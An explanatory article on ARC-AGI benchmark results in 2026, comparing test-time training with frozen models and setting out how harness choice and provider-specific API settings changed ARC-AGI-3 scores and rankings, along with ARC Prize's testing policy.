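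Past methods don't reliably indicate which kind of system won. Tufa Labs' association with MindsAI might suggest test-time training, but its entry for an ARC-AGI-3 prize in June 2026 was, according to ARC Prize, a small open language model that played by writing and running Python. Nguyen and Trinh showed that a frozen model with program checks could reach 56.67% within the limits. The winner scored almost 35 points more on the private set, so its method must have been considerably better, but the gap doesn't indicate which kind of method it was.

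A much smaller model, with 76 million weights and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This is higher than NVARC's best score of 2025, and the model has about a fiftieth as many weights as NVARC's main model.

### The same argument on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the fixed grids with small turn-based games. The games come without stated rules or goals, so a model has to try actions, observe what changes and work out what counts as winning. Because a game takes many steps, the score depends on what information carries over from one step to the next. The harness, the software that connects the model to the game, controls this.

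ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the semi-private games. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Difference (points) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
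|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Costs are for the whole test, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. The scores that drew attention, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them narrows from 60 points at medium effort to 36 at maximum. More reasoning per step raises the score considerably with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other, perhaps because the model no longer has to work the game out again from its notes. The higher-scoring harness also cost less at every setting.

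GPT-6 Astra's weights were the same under both, so the disagreement is not about test-time training. But it raises the same question of whether a procedure around the weights is part of the system being tested.

In July, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 had just scored 30.2%. OpenAI ran its model with two settings of its own API, one that retains the chain of thought between steps and one that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize answered that it used a standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

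Another dispute concerned whether the standard was neutral. The official test reached OpenAI's model through an older kind of connection, which may have lacked features that Anthropic's already offered. Even an identical harness can suit one company's model better than another's.

Chollet replied that harnesses are off limits if they are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. General-purpose API settings are acceptable if they are available to every API user and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but accepted this as long as the tester clearly reports the settings and the cost.

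By this criterion, OpenAI's settings were acceptable, and in September ARC Prize itself published scores for both harnesses. The choice of harness still affects the ranking. Paktechstan reports that in the December results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter.

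Preparation for the tests was again unequal. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than the older model in one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on data from this type of puzzle, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

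### ARC Prize's testing policy

ARC Prize reserves the label "Verified" for scores it has checked. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the policy exists to reduce confusion from self-reported results that cannot be compared.

The ARC Prize leaderboard sorts systems into groups. Base language models answer once, without extended reasoning. Reasoning systems appear at several effort levels, joined by a line that shows how scores change with more computing. Kaggle systems are contest entries that ran within the contest's budget.

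Systems are grouped by how much they reason and where they ran, so the groups don't separate adapted scores from frozen ones. NVARC's retrained model and a frozen Qwen model would both count as Kaggle systems. Makers don't have to disclose how much ARC material went into training for a system to be placed in any of the groups.

Chollet's line also applies differently to the two kinds of system. Test-time training usually builds its exercises from rotated and recoloured ARC grids, which plainly uses knowledge of the benchmark's format. The same kind of tailoring would not be allowed for a commercial model's ARC-AGI-3 score, but the Kaggle contests allow it, and teams have won prizes with it since 2024.
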